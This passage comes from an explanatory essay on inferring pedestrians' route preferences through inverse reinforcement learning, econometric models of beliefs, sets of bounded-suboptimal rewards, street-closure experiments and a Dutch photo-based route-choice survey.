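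The score can also be high even if the program learns little about preferences. Shah and colleagues suggest that a program can do well in these mazes just by working out which square is best, and even a badly biased person often ends up there. With pedestrians, the destination is already known, and the researcher wants to measure the much smaller effects of trees and crosswalks along the way.

When Shah and colleagues left out the near-optimal start, the inferred rewards earned only between −4% and 3% of the maximum on average. Yet one of these versions was the best predictor, correctly predicting 72% of an optimal person's moves in new mazes with the same rewards but different walls, compared with 62% for the planner learned from known rewards. Its inferred reward scored the same for all twelve kinds of people, as one would expect if that reward hardly depended on what they did. So the impossibility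 result is also a problem in practice, and a model can predict well, even on changed maps, when its inferred rewards are wrong.

A researcher could create walks with known rewards by paying people according to how quickly they arrive, but would then have to assume that they plan the same way when unpaid. That is doubtful, since the students in Bailenson and colleagues' experiment chose differently once they were told to find the shortest route.

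### What she wants and what she believes

Econometricians face the same problem when they try to separate preferences from beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe behaviour as the result of a reward, a discount factor and beliefs about where each action leads, and ask when these can be inferred from behaviour. The difficulty is that there are more unknowns than the choice probabilities can determine. With ten places and three actions in each, the choice probabilities give 20 independent numbers, but there are 30 unknown rewards, and unrestricted beliefs add another 270 unknowns.

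Learning both can go wrong because different combinations of beliefs and preferences can produce the same choices. The walkers at the level crossing thought the barrier was up only half the time. They valued the short cut at −2 with the barrier up and −8 with it down, so 27% of them took it. People who know that the barrier is up 90% of the time would take it just as often if they hated waiting and valued the short cut at −32 with the barrier down.

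Economists usually assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. Here, that assumption would give the answer of −32. Rawat and Rust call it a strong assumption and point out that methods which learn directly from recorded moves, without modeling beliefs, make it implicitly.

Researchers can also fix the reward and infer beliefs. Rawat and Rust give the example of professional tennis players, who presumably want to win the game. Researchers could set the reward to 1 for winning and 0 otherwise, restrict the form of the beliefs somewhat, and infer what servers believe about their chances with each direction of serve. Walkers have no such obvious reward. But if a separate study had shown that a closed barrier is worth −8, researchers could infer from the 27% that walkers believe the barrier has a one-half chance of being closed.

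Putting up a sign with the true odds would distinguish the two explanations. Use of the short cut should rise from 27% to 80% if people had the odds wrong, and stay at 27% if they hate waiting. Rawat and Rust note that there is still relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people who are not fully rational, or on telling false beliefs from an inability to optimise.

### A range of rewards instead of one

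All these methods try to name the planner. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, only ask how much worse than the best a person's behaviour might be. For each person $k$, the researcher declares a limit $\epsilon_k$ and keeps every reward $r$ for which

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) - J_r(\pi_k) \le \epsilon_k .$$

Here $J_r(\pi)$ is the average total reward that behaviour $\pi$ earns under $r$, and $\pi_k$ is what person $k$ did. The answer is the set of rewards that pass the test for everybody. Whether people fall short through noise, habit or a rule of thumb makes no difference.

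The hundred walks from the station give an example of such an answer. We treat the walkers as one person and fix the value of 100 m of walking at −1, so that the limit can be expressed as a distance.

| Largest average shortfall allowed | Crosswalk as extra walking | Extra walking for 100 m of greenery |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 50 m | 33 m |
| 10 m | 25 to 60 m | 22 to 50 m |
| 30 m | −25 to 80 m | 0 to 83 m |

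With no shortfall allowed, this is the exact optimiser's answer. With 30 m allowed, the walks aren't enough to tell whether people dislike crosswalks. The soft-optimal fit put a crosswalk at 11 m and 100 m of greenery at 45 m. If all of its randomness is counted as mistakes, it implies an average shortfall of 28 m, so it fits within the 30 m limit in the last row but not the limit in the row above.

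The inferred preferences now depend on how far short of the best route the researcher allows a walker to fall. The walker who took 420 m instead of 400 m to save thought falls short by 20 m. A limit of 30 m keeps her true reward in the set, but a limit of 10 m excludes it and leaves only rewards under which the longer route has some attraction. To choose the limit, the researcher has to know how badly people do by their own standards, which is close to what the research was meant to find out.

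If the limits are right, adding more people can only narrow the set and never excludes the true reward. Kim and colleagues also prove that nobody in the sample has to be near-optimal. Poor walkers can rule out wrong rewards too, if they vary enough in where they go and each falls short of optimal by nearly as much as the researcher declared. Kim and colleagues constructed cases in which their set closes in on the right rewards while a maximum-entropy method keeps a fixed error, but these cases show only that such a gap is possible. Their experiments used grids and language models, so the width of the ranges for real streets is still unknown.

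### Tests on real streets

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows what a person does in every situation, including every experiment, so no experiment can rule out a walker who prefers long routes but always picks the one she likes least. Experiments are useful once the researcher has dismissed such planners and only a few plausible ones remain.

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, give a reason to change the streets and not merely watch them. They study someone who repeatedly chooses between options and learns how often each succeeds. Apply this to a short cut through a gate that is open on 60% of days, and a walker who remembers a quarter of the locked days as open. She behaves exactly like a person with a perfect memory whose gate is open on 70% of days. An observer who sees only choices can never tell them apart. (On a real street the researcher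 can at least count how often the gate is open.)

They also prove that a run of forced failures can expose confirmation bias, in which people discount bad results that contradict what they expect. If the city locked the gate for long enough, an unbiased walker would stop trying it, but a strongly biased walker would keep trying, as would someone walking out of habit. The test can also fail for a bias that doesn't depend on what the person expects.

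A street closure can help show whether people avoid a route because they dislike it or because they don't know it exists. In the earlier example, the green route C had a share of 45% if everyone knew it and 23% if half the walkers had never heard of it. Suppose the city closes A and B for two weeks, so everybody has to find C. If C's share settles at about 45% after A and B reopen, its share was low before the closure because some walkers didn't know it. If the share falls back to 23%, people had probably known C and not liked it enough. New habits could also keep the share high, so the researcher should follow people for some months and compare them with walkers on streets that stayed open.

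A new path may be shorter but start in the wrong direction, a combination the old map lacked. People who use direction to guess distance should gradually start taking the path as they discover it is shorter, while people who like facing their destination should keep avoiding it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* includes a model of such gradual learners, who come to choose better actions more often. A walker who tries the path once, in the rain, and never returns does not fit that model.

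Tran and colleagues found only limited evidence from real interventions in transport. In field experiments that Rawat and Rust cite, economists fitted a model to the control group alone, and it accurately predicted how the treatment group would respond. This procedure is worth copying. A city could fit its model where nothing has changed and publish the prediction before opening a new path.

When a study follows the same people in familiar and unfamiliar districts, what they know differs between the districts, but their tastes presumably stay much the same. The estimates in this table are invented.

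| District | Length (100 m) | Crosswalk | Direction (100 units of angle cost) | Crosswalk as extra walking | Direction as extra walking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | −1.0 | −0.50 | −0.2 | 50 m | 20 m |
| Unfamiliar | −0.5 | −0.25 | −1.0 | 50 m | 200 m |

The first two weights halve together, so people choose more randomly in the unfamiliar district but make the same trade-off between distance and crossings. Direction becomes ten times as important relative to distance, which suggests that people rely on it when they don't know the streets. But worry about getting lost, which is a real preference, would have the same effect. Giving half of the people a phone number to call if they get lost might reduce the worry without telling them how long any route is.

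**There-and-back trips** separate a liking for a street from the effect of the direction of travel, but they don't show why direction matters. They are more informative when combined with the other tests. If people's outward and return routes grow more alike as they get to know a district, the difference was probably due to planning. Half the participants should start from each end, to avoid the fixed order that made Montello and colleagues' campus results hard to interpret.

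#### Choosing between pictures

A survey can remove most of the planning by showing people two routes and stating how long each takes. Kastelein (2026) did this in the Netherlands for a Delft master's thesis, *A Computer Vision–Enriched Discrete Choice Model for Pedestrian Route Choice Preferences*. Each route was presented as a walking time and one photograph of a street. People chose routes for four kinds of trip: to public transport, to work or school, home, and in their free time. Visible greenery had the clearest and most consistent positive effect on route choice, and walking time mattered more on trips with a practical purpose.

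Because the survey states the walking times, people don't need to use direction to guess distance. Adding an arrow towards the destination would therefore test whether they like facing it for its own sake. If they do, 45% should choose the path discussed earlier that saves 80 m, compared with 69% if they had only been using direction to guess distance.

If we treat the weights from such a survey as the known reward and attribute whatever is odd about people's real walks to their planning, we may mistake errors in the weights for effects of planning. As Kastelein acknowledges, the respondents never walked the extra minutes, so they may have overstated how far they would walk for trees. The survey also represents a whole route with one photograph, which puts the greenery right in front of people who might not notice it on the way to a train.

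Suppose people say in a survey that they would walk an extra 50 m for 100 m of greenery, but their routes imply 18 m, roughly as in Yokohama. They may not know where the green streets are, or they may have overstated how much they care about greenery. To find out, the researcher could tell people before they choose between routes that they will have to walk one of their choices, drawn by lot, so they know they might have to walk the extra distance. Later, the same people could find their own way between the same two places, without being given times or pictures. If they still accept the extra 50 m in the first test but walk past the green street without turning into it in the second, a lack of interest in greenery is unlikely to be the reason.
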